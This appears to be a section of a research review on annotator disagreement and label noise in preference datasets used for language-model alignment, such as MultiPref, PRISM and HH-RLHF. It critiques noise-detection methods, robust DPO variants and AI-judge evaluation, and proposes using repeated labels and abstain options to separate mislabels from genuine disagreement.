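AI judges also tend to pick a winner whether or not annotators agree. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare MultiPref responses, it declared a winner on 73.8% of divergent pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. Where annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. On underspecified prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user to clarify. The win rates reported for robust methods may partly reflect these biases.

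### Style and values

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, but the moral concern about erasing minorities has little to do with length. Someone who wanted 356 words and got 53 can see that the answer is too short and ask for more, whereas a low-income student who never hears about the Pell Grant doesn't know to ask about it.

Disagreements over safety and refusals are closer to the student's case. In MultiPref, at least 25% of the divergent pairs that the researchers coded involve a refusal, and at most 41% involve a refusal or a safety question, depending on how much the categories overlap. In HelpSteer2, the figure is about 4%. Much of this difference probably comes from the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The boundary between these disagreements and differences of taste isn't sharp. Two refusals may differ only in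 tone, and whether a reader can follow a complicated explanation is more than a matter of taste.

To study values more directly, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. The participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated responses on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers encouraged participants to raise topics that were controversial or mattered to them, and told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, which limited disagreement about length.

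Participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating them 86 to 89 on average. Their ratings of whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. Participants still differed when they asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists.

Model rankings also shifted between regions. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from samples of 100 people are noisy. Formatting, refusals and similar features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The remaining 94% includes differences in values, but also in quality, in how carefully people rated and in how they used the scale.

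In the US sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Chance would give 25%, so some models were better than others, but most people preferred something else. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 white participants choose one model for everyone. Their choice led to a higher average rating across the population than the choice of a representative group of 100, but non-white participants were worse off.

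*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to each everyday chatbot prompt. The researchers had curated three of the four to express different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone struggling with a loss. In every country, most people's average choices fell near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned clearly in each direction.

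Part of that spread must be chance, because each participant made only about seven choices on each of the two main value dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who picked at random among the curated responses would also cluster around the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

Annotators usually compare responses that a language model has sampled independently, and those responses tend to express similar values. When the survey's researchers sampled sets of four responses to a survey prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one that favoured traditional values. The English responses of 21 leading models matched the values of only 41% of participants. A religious user who has to choose between two secular replies can express a preference about length or tone, but not about faith. Counts from ordinary datasets therefore probably understate how much people disagree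 over values.

Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional response to 60%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. These explanations could help researchers distinguish considered disagreement from careless disagreement.

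### Answers without a settled preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposing case that some people may have no stable preference to record. It draws on research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave very different answers to the same political question at different times. An answer from somebody who holds no opinion is called a non-attitude. People also construct preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check for such responses before deciding how to combine or preserve preferences.

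Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which PRISM participants had rated nearly the same thing twice. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. Even this may overstate the inconsistency, because in about half of those 136 the participant was rating two different responses. They also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the 20%. The higher figure may come from a much larger set of pairs, matched by prompt, which seems to include different responses to the same question.

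Only 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. The researchers judged 25 of them (57%) to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. In one case, a participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But the 57% is a share of cases selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't estimate how many preference labels are non-attitudes. All 25 concerned small talk or factual questions. The researchers classified none of the inconsistent ratings on subjective or value-laden content as non-attitudes, partly because they reserved that category for content on which a stable preference is implausible.

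PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, shows more instability. When two prompts made the same request in different words, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

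The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes a simulation that drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%, while the two counts together would be almost exactly the published figure. The 18.6% therefore seems to include reversals from keeping only the less consistent annotators.

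"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning in this test. The researchers measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with that person's ratings of random groups of prompts. They did not ask anyone to rate the same prompt twice. An annotator who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones can therefore look less consistent than one who rates every prompt on the theme as very harmful.

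The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. It also means the filter removes many of the more lenient annotators, who may have considered their views carefully. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Still, their central point is sound, and it weakens any claim that every dissenting label should be protected. But it doesn't support discounting only the dissenting labels, which is what Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO do at their default settings. If 40 of the 100 necklace annotators had no preference and split evenly, 20 of the 80 majority labels would reflect no preference, as would all 20 minority labels.

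### More than one acceptable answer

Forced choices can also make people look more divided than they are. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on local questions of culture, language, religion and policy. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses, marked each response as acceptable or not, and gave a short reason. They could accept all three responses or none.

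On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. A method that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others. The paper opens with the example of when Malaysia became independent. People could reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

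The 79% figure is weaker evidence of Malaysia's different cultural perspectives than Chua and colleagues suggest. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

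The study measured acceptance rather than disagreement, so it doesn't show how many minority labels reflect real disagreement. It does suggest that overriding someone's preference sometimes does them little harm. Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time, and a forced choice would have recorded each of those judgments as a vote for one acceptable answer over another. Some of the 20 people who chose the long necklace answer might have been content with the short one, but their labels don't show whether they were.

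### How much of the dissent is real

The coding by Zhang and colleagues suggests that at most about three quarters of disagreements reflect real differences in preference. The rest may have arisen only because an annotator missed a false statement, and some of the three quarters are probably also mistakes, made on pairs that happen to differ in style.

A lower estimate depends on how often annotators slip. The table assumes four annotators per pair and independent slips, and again ignores ties and the strength of preferences. The last two columns give the smallest share of divergent pairs that must be contested to explain the observed rates.

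| Slip rate | Pairs that slips alone would make divergent | Contested share, MultiPref | Contested share, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 87% | 73% |
| 5% | 19% | 64% | 28% |
| 10% | 34% | 18% | not possible |

A slip rate of 10% is impossible for HelpSteer2 under these assumptions, because it would create more divergence than the dataset contains. For MultiPref, the same rate would leave little divergence for real disagreement to explain. Neither dataset's slip rate is known, and measuring it would require asking the same annotators the same questions again.

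Between half and three quarters of the divergent pairs in these datasets probably reflect a real difference between people. This estimate is a judgment based on the coded reasons and on slip rates of a few percent, and the figure for HelpSteer2 could be lower. Most of those differences concern length, format or how to read the prompt. Disagreements over safety and refusals make up perhaps a quarter to two fifths of the total in MultiPref and very little in HelpSteer2, although annotators probably had few chances to disagree about values in either dataset.

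## What noise detectors flag and what their tests measure

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a developer can't count how many people disagreed. Several research groups instead offer detectors that use a trained model to flag labels as wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues built one on Hölder-DPO and applied it to human labels, so their work shows what such a method removes in practice.

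### From model probabilities to a noise rate

The detector first trains a model on all the labels with the Hölder-DPO loss, which gives almost no weight to labels that the model gives a low probability. It then estimates what share of the labels are flipped, sorts the labels by the probability $s$ that the model gives them, and removes that share, starting with the lowest $s$.

It may seem odd that anyone can estimate a noise rate without a single label known to be clean. The trick is to assume that the loss ignores flipped labels completely. Training then fits the model to the clean labels alone, which make up only $1-\varepsilon$ of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues add a scaling factor to the model, solve for the value that fits best, and take it as the clean share. Their formula simplifies to

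$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}(s)\,\operatorname{mean}(s^{\gamma})}{\operatorname{mean}(s^{1+\gamma})},$$

where the means run over all labels. The estimate is zero when the model gives every label the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities spread out. In effect it measures how unequal the model's probabilities are.

We can try the formula on imaginary datasets that contain no mislabels at all, with $\gamma$ at its default of 2.

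| Annotators' preferences | Model's probability for the majority response | Estimated contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on every pair | 0.99 on every pair | 0% |
| Unanimous on every pair | 0.9 on half the pairs, 0.5 on the rest | 13% |
| 80–20 on every pair | 0.8 | 14% |
| 80–20 on every pair | 1 | 20% |
| 60–40 on every pair | 1 | 40% |

In a free fit, the default loss pushes the model to certainty, as in the last two rows. The detector then counts the whole minority as contamination and removes exactly those labels. It would also estimate 20% contamination for unanimous pairs with a fifth of their labels flipped. The estimate can also be positive because the model hasn't learned half of the pairs, as in the second row.

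### Accuracy on artificial flips

To test the detector, the researchers flipped labels at random and checked whether it found the flipped ones. On the film-review pairs, the estimated noise rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. With 40% of the labels flipped, the estimate depended heavily on $\gamma$. The last two columns below follow from the published estimates and precision.

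| $\gamma$ | Estimated flip rate | Removed labels that were flips | Flips removed | Flips among the labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 (default) | 24% | 93% | 55% | 24% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 10% |

At the default setting, the detector is usually right about the labels it removes, but it misses almost half of the flips. A setting of 6 gives nearly the correct rate, but a developer who didn't already know that rate would have no way to choose it.

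Fujisawa and colleagues report nearly perfect detection on a second dataset, Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's helpfulness-and-harmlessness dataset (HH-RLHF) in which answers written by GPT-4 replace the low-quality responses. This is an easy test, since a model may only need to recognize GPT-4's writing to find a flipped label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), who also used Golden HH in *When Human Preferences Flip*, point out the large gap between its preferred and rejected responses, which come from distinct distributions. Plain DPO trained on its unflipped labels ranked 98.9% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% on another common dataset, UltraFeedback.

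### Two criteria in one dataset

Fujisawa and colleagues then ran the detector on the original HH-RLHF labels without adding any flips, and it estimated that about 25% were wrong. When they read some of the removed pairs, they noticed that the user often asked for something a model ought to refuse and both responses gave information anyway. In one of the two pairs they print, the user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings, and both responses offer suggestions.

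Fujisawa and colleagues explain that the annotator marked the rejected response in these pairs as worse because it was slightly more informative. They write that the opposite should hold "from a helpfulness perspective" and conclude that the label is flipped.

But the annotator may never have been asked which response was more helpful. Anthropic's paper on the dataset, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), describes two separate collections. In one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response, and the response they didn't choose was treated as preferred in training. An annotator who marks the more informative advice about hidden cameras as more harmful is following the second instruction correctly.

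The collection method also explains why both responses so often give information. Each conversation continued from the response the worker chose, which in the second collection was the more harmful one, so after a few turns the model was often already cooperating.

So some of the flagged labels may be correct answers to a different question. This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt that it explains most of the 25%. Because workers tried to provoke harm in only one of the collections, a model trained on both might be able to infer the criterion from the prompt, and a request about hidden cameras would be a strong hint. Where both responses are harmful, the choice between them may also be close, and some workers may just have got it wrong. (Anthropic left out comparisons on which the worker gave the weakest available preference, which should have removed many of the closest calls.)

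The pattern in the removed pairs is weaker evidence for either explanation than it looks. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses 35,908 harmlessness pairs and 34,873 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. If the researchers' data had a similar mix, a random quarter of it would also have contained thousands of harmful requests.

The helpfulness and harmlessness criteria differ a great deal. In experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels picked the more helpful response in 72.6% of test pairs. A model trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 49.5%, no better than chance.

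HH-RLHF has separate helpfulness and harmlessness subsets, so anyone with the list of removed pairs could fairly easily count how many came from each. If the detector removes about the same share of both, the mixture of criteria is probably not the main cause. If it removes a much larger share of the harmlessness labels, the next step is to train on that subset alone and check whether the model still assigns the same labels low probability. New annotators could also judge a sample of removed and retained pairs under each instruction, without knowing which pairs the detector had removed. If they confirm a label under its original instruction and reverse it under the other, the label is not a mislabel.

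Fujisawa and colleagues found that removing the flagged labels raised the win rate of every training method they tried, and that plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. They call the model that judged the wins GPT-4, though their list of models gives it as GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller and cheaper model. The higher win rates show that removing the labels led to answers this judge rates higher. If the judge tends to give informative answers higher ratings, a model trained without the labels that penalize them would win more often, whether or not those labels were mistakes.

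### Other estimates for the same dataset

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher noise rate for HH-RLHF, 38.97%. That estimate comes from Cleanlab, not from the paper's own training method. Cleanlab is an open-source tool that compares each label with a classifier's predictions and flags labels that look wrong.

Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 39%. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that the HH-RLHF training set has 161,000 pairs, about half the number of samples. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single responses, so they apparently split each pair and labelled one response good and the other bad. If so, the 39% is a share of responses and can't be read as a share of reversed preferences.

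Splitting pairs creates apparent errors even when all the labels are right. Suppose that responses vary in quality, annotators always choose the better of two, and a classifier measures quality perfectly but evaluates one response at a time. Its best guess is that above-average responses won and below-average ones lost. This misjudges a quarter of the responses, because good responses sometimes meet better ones and bad responses sometimes meet worse ones. Cleanlab would report some of these as errors, but fewer than a quarter of all responses, because it flags only the more confident contradictions.

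The same table lists SHP, another dataset of human preferences, at 47.77%. It is more likely that the classifier could hardly predict SHP's labels than that almost half of them were reversed at random, which would leave them with almost no information about what people prefer.

*RLTHF* (2025) uses a simpler method. It trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF, reversed the 25% that differed from the model's predictions, and treated the resulting labels as the truth in all its experiments. Hölder-DPO produced the same figure, but both methods treat a label as an annotator error when a model trained on the same data assigns it a low probability, so the match isn't independent confirmation. In support of the reversal, the paper reports that DPO had a better overall win rate with the corrected dataset than with the original labels.

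*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs and kept only the 8% with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. The main reason for the exclusions was that 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. The paper discusses this as label noise, but also explains that "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful, not less safe. Most of the discarded labels could therefore be correct answers to the question the annotators were asked.

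| Method | What counts against a label in HH-RLHF | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Low probability under a model trained with Hölder-DPO | 25% of pairs |
| *RLTHF* | Negative margin under a reward model | 25% of pairs |
| Pan and colleagues | Cleanlab flags it | 39% of samples, apparently single responses |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | GPT-4o-mini doesn't find one safe and one unsafe response in the expected order | 92% of pairs |

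The ranking of datasets by noise can also depend on the detection method. Cleanlab flagged only 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, the lowest share among the five datasets that Pan and colleagues examined. The safety filter discarded 84% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs it was given, mostly because both responses were unsafe and annotators had marked the safer one as preferred.

Changing the reference model affects which labels get flagged and how often people agree that those labels are wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared proposed label reversals with human judgments. People agreed with 57% of the reversals from a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 61% of those from one with 27 billion. They agreed with 92% of the reversals from the paper's own filter, which combines two reward models.

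That last figure is good evidence that a careful filter can find real mistakes, but the standard for success should be higher than 50%. On the necklace pair, a new annotator would contradict a considered minority label 80% of the time, because 80% of people prefer the short response. Agreement of 57% or 61% is therefore compatible with very few mistakes, while 92% means the reversed labels were mostly errors or the views of very small minorities.

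*Two Minds Better Than One* suggests having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of a dataset to estimate its noise rate. Using human experts at least avoids relying on the model that produced the flags, but either way, the method counts every difference between the original and new labels as noise. If annotators split 80–20 on every pair, two chosen at random would disagree on 32% of pairs without either making a mistake.

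### Flips without a minority

Researchers usually test robust methods by deliberately adding label errors. Cho and colleagues flipped up to 30% of labels at random, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) uses the same procedure on the helpful part of HH-RLHF. The tester then knows exactly which labels are wrong, and none of the flipped labels expresses anyone's preference.

Many tests remove contested pairs beforehand. Fujisawa and colleagues kept only film-review pairs with a clear winner, and Xu and colleagues dropped the UltraFeedback pairs with the closest scores, almost a third of the training data. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so even the full dataset contains no human minority preferences.

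This filtering makes detectors look more accurate than they would be on real disagreement. Suppose a detector flags every label on the less popular side. On a unanimous pair with 100 labels, 10 of them flipped, it flags only those 10 and is right every time. On the necklace pair, flipping 10% of the labels at random would reverse about 8 majority labels and 2 minority ones. The less popular side would then have about 26 labels, 8 of them flipped and 18 that the annotators meant, so the detector would be right about 31% of the time.

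Another objection to random flips, from Xu and colleagues, is that people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Their method, FA-DPO, learns a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as response length. To test it, they reversed labels according to a hidden rule based on such features. With 40% of the labels in Golden HH reversed this way, FA-DPO ranked 98.8% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% for plain DPO.

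FA-DPO detects systematic label reversals well, but a second criterion can produce the same kind of pattern. If the annotators who judged harmlessness mostly saw short responses, the method could learn that labels on short responses tend to be "flipped". Once its estimated probability of a flip for a pair passes one half, it trains on the opposite of the label. The simulation can't reveal this problem, because every systematic reversal in it is an error by definition.

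When the researchers added no flipped labels, FA-DPO's win rate was within half a point of the best competing method's on both datasets. Its large advantage comes from the tests where they did add them.

### One judge

Most of these studies evaluate the finished model by having a single AI judge compare its responses with others. The judge reflects one set of preferences, as do the automatic image scores used to test Adaptive-DPO. If those preferences match the majority's, the win rate goes up when the model stops serving everyone else.

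Replacing the judge with a representative panel of people would help only if the researchers also reported results by group. If a method raises the win rate from 50% to 55% among four fifths of people and lowers it from 50% to 40% among the rest, the overall win rate rises to 52%.

Judged win rates can also be insensitive to the labels. In one of the experiments by Xu and colleagues, flipping 40% of the UltraFeedback training labels reduced plain DPO's accuracy on test pairs from 68% to 52%, close to chance. Its win rate against the model it started from, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, fell only from 67% to 64%. A measure that changes so little when accuracy drops this far is unlikely to detect the loss of one group's preferences.

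### An adequate test

A better test would start with pairs that several identified people have labelled, such as those in MultiPref or Community Alignment. Researchers would train on one label per pair, as developers usually do, and keep the other labels for scoring. The comparison has to include plain DPO, because it already favours the majority's response.

The held-out labels can show whether a loss has made the model too certain about pairs on which annotators disagree. Across the test pairs where the trained model gives one response a probability of about 0.95, the model is overconfident if only 80% of the held-out labels favour that response. To test contested pairs specifically, the researchers could use some of the held-out labels to find those pairs and the rest to score the model on them, so that chance splits don't distort the result.

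A robust loss shouldn't reproduce the observed split exactly, since some labels are slips. If annotators slip 5% of the time, a true 80–20 split appears in the data as 77–23. An ideal method would recover the true preference probability of 0.80, while plain DPO would give 0.77 and a default Dr. DPO or Hölder-DPO would give 1. Researchers would need a separate estimate of the slip rate to know the target. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues make the related proposal that reward models should treat disagreement on an item differently depending on whether people answer that item reliably.

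Artificial flips would still be useful if researchers added them to contested pairs as well as clear ones. They could then report how many of the labels a method discounts are flips and how many are original minority labels. Detector studies would report these two counts instead of a single precision figure.

Finally, people from different groups would judge the finished model's responses. The groups could be based on background, on the criterion each person was asked to apply, or on preferences measured in a separate set of pairs. They shouldn't be based on the model's own margins, because those are being tested. Reliably detecting a five-point drop in one group's win rate would take roughly 1,600 judgments per model from that group. If the group makes up a fifth of the population, random sampling would take about 8,000 judgments per model to get that many, so it makes sense to recruit extra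 people from smaller groups.

Having people relabel data is expensive, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who developed Adaptive-DPO for image models, argue that it is almost impossible for larger datasets. But the test needs only a relabeled sample, and developers could use the result for every later dataset of the same kind.

No published study appears to have run such a test on a robust loss. *DARC* (2026), which proposes a disagreement-aware way to choose responses, comes close because it includes cDPO and rDPO among the policies it compares, but its selection rule relies on an estimated proxy for disagreement. Cao and colleagues trained RE-PO on MultiPref and measured its overall win rate. Cho and colleagues used MultiPref to check their tie weights, which tests how their method sorts labels but not how the trained model serves the people who disagreed.

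## How to tell a mislabel from a real disagreement

We can't tell from vote counts alone how many of the 20 people who dissented about the necklace made a mistake. Saravanan and colleagues proved this and also worked out which extra questions would help.

### What forced choices reveal

In their model, every annotator has a stable type $z$, which covers everything lasting about the person that bears on the choice. Asked about a pair, the person may prefer the first response (+1), prefer the second (−1) or have no strict preference (0). Let $m(z)$ be the average of these values for people of type $z$, and $a(z)$ their probability of having no preference. Three numbers then describe the pair:

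$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(z)], \qquad \tau = \operatorname{Var}(m(z)), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(z)].$$

The average preference $\mu$ runs from −1 to 1. Persistent disagreement $\tau$ measures how much people's own averages differ. The share $\alpha$ covers ties, refusals and responses that a person can't compare.

If the form demands a choice and people without a preference toss a fair coin, the share who choose the first response is $(1+\mu)/2$. Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in that formula. For the necklaces, 80% gives $\mu = 0.6$, and more labels will only make that figure more precise. The same labels are compatible with any non-negative $\tau$ and $\alpha$ that satisfy

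$$|\mu| + \alpha \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu^2 + \tau + \alpha \le 1,$$

and with no others. On the necklace pair, $\alpha$ could be anything from 0 to 0.4, and $\tau$ anything from 0 to $0.64 - \alpha$.

The right response depends on $\tau$ and $\alpha$. If the dissent is random, the developer should remove it. If it is persistent, the developer might personalize the model, and if many people have no preference, it makes sense to ask a better question. If two populations call for different actions but produce the same distribution of labels, any rule that uses only the labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A robust loss is one such rule, and it relies on an assumption about $\tau$ and $\alpha$ that no one can confirm from the labels.

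### Asking the same person twice

The table lists the three earlier populations that could explain the 80–20 split and adds a fourth, in which 83% of people prefer the short response, 17% prefer the long one, and everyone mistakenly picks the response they don't prefer 5% of the time.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Of the 20 dissenters, how many repeat their choice | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ |
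|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the short response four times in five | 32% | 32% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 always pick the short response, 20 always the long one | 32% | 0% | 20 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 60 prefer the short response, 40 have no preference | 32% | 20% | 10 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Two camps, with 5% slips | 32% | 9.5% | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

Two different annotators disagree 32% of the time in every row, since $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. The rows differ only when the same person answers again. If everyone is equally erratic, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If there are two fixed camps, they never contradict themselves. In general, two people disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$ and one person disagrees with themselves with probability $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$, so

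$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The row with slips also shows why a dissenting label deserves some suspicion. About 4 of its 20 dissenting labels are slips, compared with fewer than 1 of its 80 majority labels, so a dissenting label is about 20 times as likely to be a slip. But about four fifths of the dissenters meant what they chose.

Self-disagreement also gives an estimate of the flip rate, which users of robust methods otherwise have to assume. If slips are the only reason people contradict themselves, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ produces self-disagreement of $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so self-disagreement of 9.5% implies a flip rate of 5%. Indecision also causes self-disagreement, so the estimate is an upper limit on the rate of slips.

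The earlier calculation of how much divergence in MultiPref is real depended on whether annotators slip 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. At those rates, annotators who labeled the same pair twice would disagree with themselves 4%, 9.5% or 18% of the time. About 1,000 repeated labels, each from a different annotator or pair, would measure the actual rate of self-disagreement to within two or three percentage points, enough to tell the three cases apart.

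### Letting people abstain

Repeats identify $\tau$ but not $\alpha$. A "no preference" button measures $\alpha$ directly, as the share of people who press it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the button alone doesn't identify $\tau$, so a developer who wants all three numbers needs both the button and repeats. MultiPref already lets annotators declare a tie but lacks repeats.

The button matters more if undecided people don't choose at random. Suppose 60 of the 100 annotators have no preference about the necklaces and all pick the short response because it is quicker to read. The other 40 could be evenly divided, and the labels would still come out 80–20. Saravanan and colleagues show that when undecided people lean one way by an unknown amount, forced choices no longer reveal even $\mu$.

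A single abstain button also groups people who find the responses equally good with people who can't compare them, and separate buttons would distinguish them. Repeating the question with both buttons shows whether the same people abstain each time, and whether people who often abstain have different preferences from others when they do choose.

An abstain option changes how people answer as well as recording when they abstain. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically shifted the distribution of answers. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that annotators rarely used such an option in GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, where only 3,411 of 211,225 rows (1.6%) are marked as very unclear. The same paper describes an annotator in another dataset who named a core emotion for just 184 of 1,677 items. Anyone who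 reads the blanks as negative judgments will see a lot of disagreement where the annotator may simply have given no judgment. Preference datasets should therefore record a skipped pair differently from a declared tie.

### How many repeats are enough

Saravanan and colleagues propose a simple rule. The developer asks again if the estimated $\alpha$ is above some threshold, otherwise personalizes if $\tau$ is above a threshold, and otherwise treats the dissent as noise. If every true value lies at least $\Gamma$ from its threshold, the rule gets all $Q$ pairs right with probability $1-\delta$ when each pair has at least

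$$n_{\text{repeat}} = \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{forced}} = \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

repeated, forced-choice and abstention-enabled answers. For one pair, with $\Gamma = 0.2$ and a 5% risk of error, that comes to about 3,800 people asked twice, 15,300 forced choices and 240 answers with the button.

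Nobody will collect that much data about necklaces, but these guarantees are for the worst case. The paper's simulation used 360 artificial pairs, split equally by whether the right response was to remove noise, personalize or ask again. Each pair had 512 forced choices, to which Saravanan and colleagues added between 2 and 64 repeats and the same number of answers with the button. Forced choices alone did no better than chance. Repeats alone couldn't distinguish pairs with many undecided people from the others, and the button alone couldn't separate noise from persistent disagreement. Only the combination recovered all three groups.

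A rough calculation from the simulation's settings suggests that the combined rule would mistake over a quarter of the purely noisy pairs for persistent disagreement with 16 repeats per pair, and about one in seven with 64. The simulation also generated its data from the model itself, so it can't show whether real annotators behave this way.

A developer who only needs to distinguish the two extreme populations in the table can do so with much less work by asking the 20 dissenters to choose again. About 4 would repeat their choice if everyone is erratic, and all 20 would if there are two camps. Even asking just one dissenter helps, because a repeated choice multiplies the odds of two camps by five.

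### Where repeats mislead

The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their type is known, but memory breaks that assumption. If erratic annotators copied their first answer half the time, self-disagreement would fall from 32% to 16%, and $\tau$ would appear to be 0.32 when it is zero. Waiting longer before asking again helps people forget, but it also gives them time to change their minds, which makes real disagreement look like noise. Swapping the positions of the two responses the second time is an easy safeguard, because someone who always clicks on the left will then contradict themselves.

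A more serious problem is that $\tau$ includes every lasting difference between people, and some of these are mistakes. An annotator who misread the guidelines as always rewarding thoroughness will choose the 356-word response every time, and so will one who values detail. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement may come from different rubrics or readings of the task.

Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each annotator can be perfectly consistent. They recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criterion, or testing for differential item functioning, a method used in educational testing to find questions that groups answer differently even though their other answers match. Different readings of "helpful" call for clearer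 instructions, whereas different values may justify personalization.

### Annotator identities

Many developers could get something close to a repeat without asking anyone again if they recorded who gave each label. Suppose an annotator has labelled 20 pairs that differ mainly in length, and most people prefer the shorter response in each. If this annotator shared the majority's taste and slipped 5% of the time, they would pick the longer response about once. If they picked it 16 times, their necklace label is part of a pattern and almost certainly not a slip.

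Storing a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator is easy, but it is expensive to have each one label enough similar pairs for a pattern to emerge. Even then, the pattern could reflect taste, a misread guideline, or a habit of picking the longer response without reading either one. Control pairs in which the longer response is plainly wrong will identify the annotators who don't read.

Demographic information is a poor substitute for an annotator identifier. *Who and What?* (2026) analyses how features of texts and annotators affect labels, and concludes that individual differences on particular items may drive much of the variation, more than annotator characteristics alone. An annotator's age and gender would therefore be of little help in judging whether they meant to choose the long necklace answer. Mixture models, which the next section covers, infer annotator types from the labels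 instead.

### Reasons and second thoughts

A mislabel is a label that its own annotator would withdraw, so the obvious test is to ask the annotator to reconsider. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a given text, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items, giving one or more labels per item and a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

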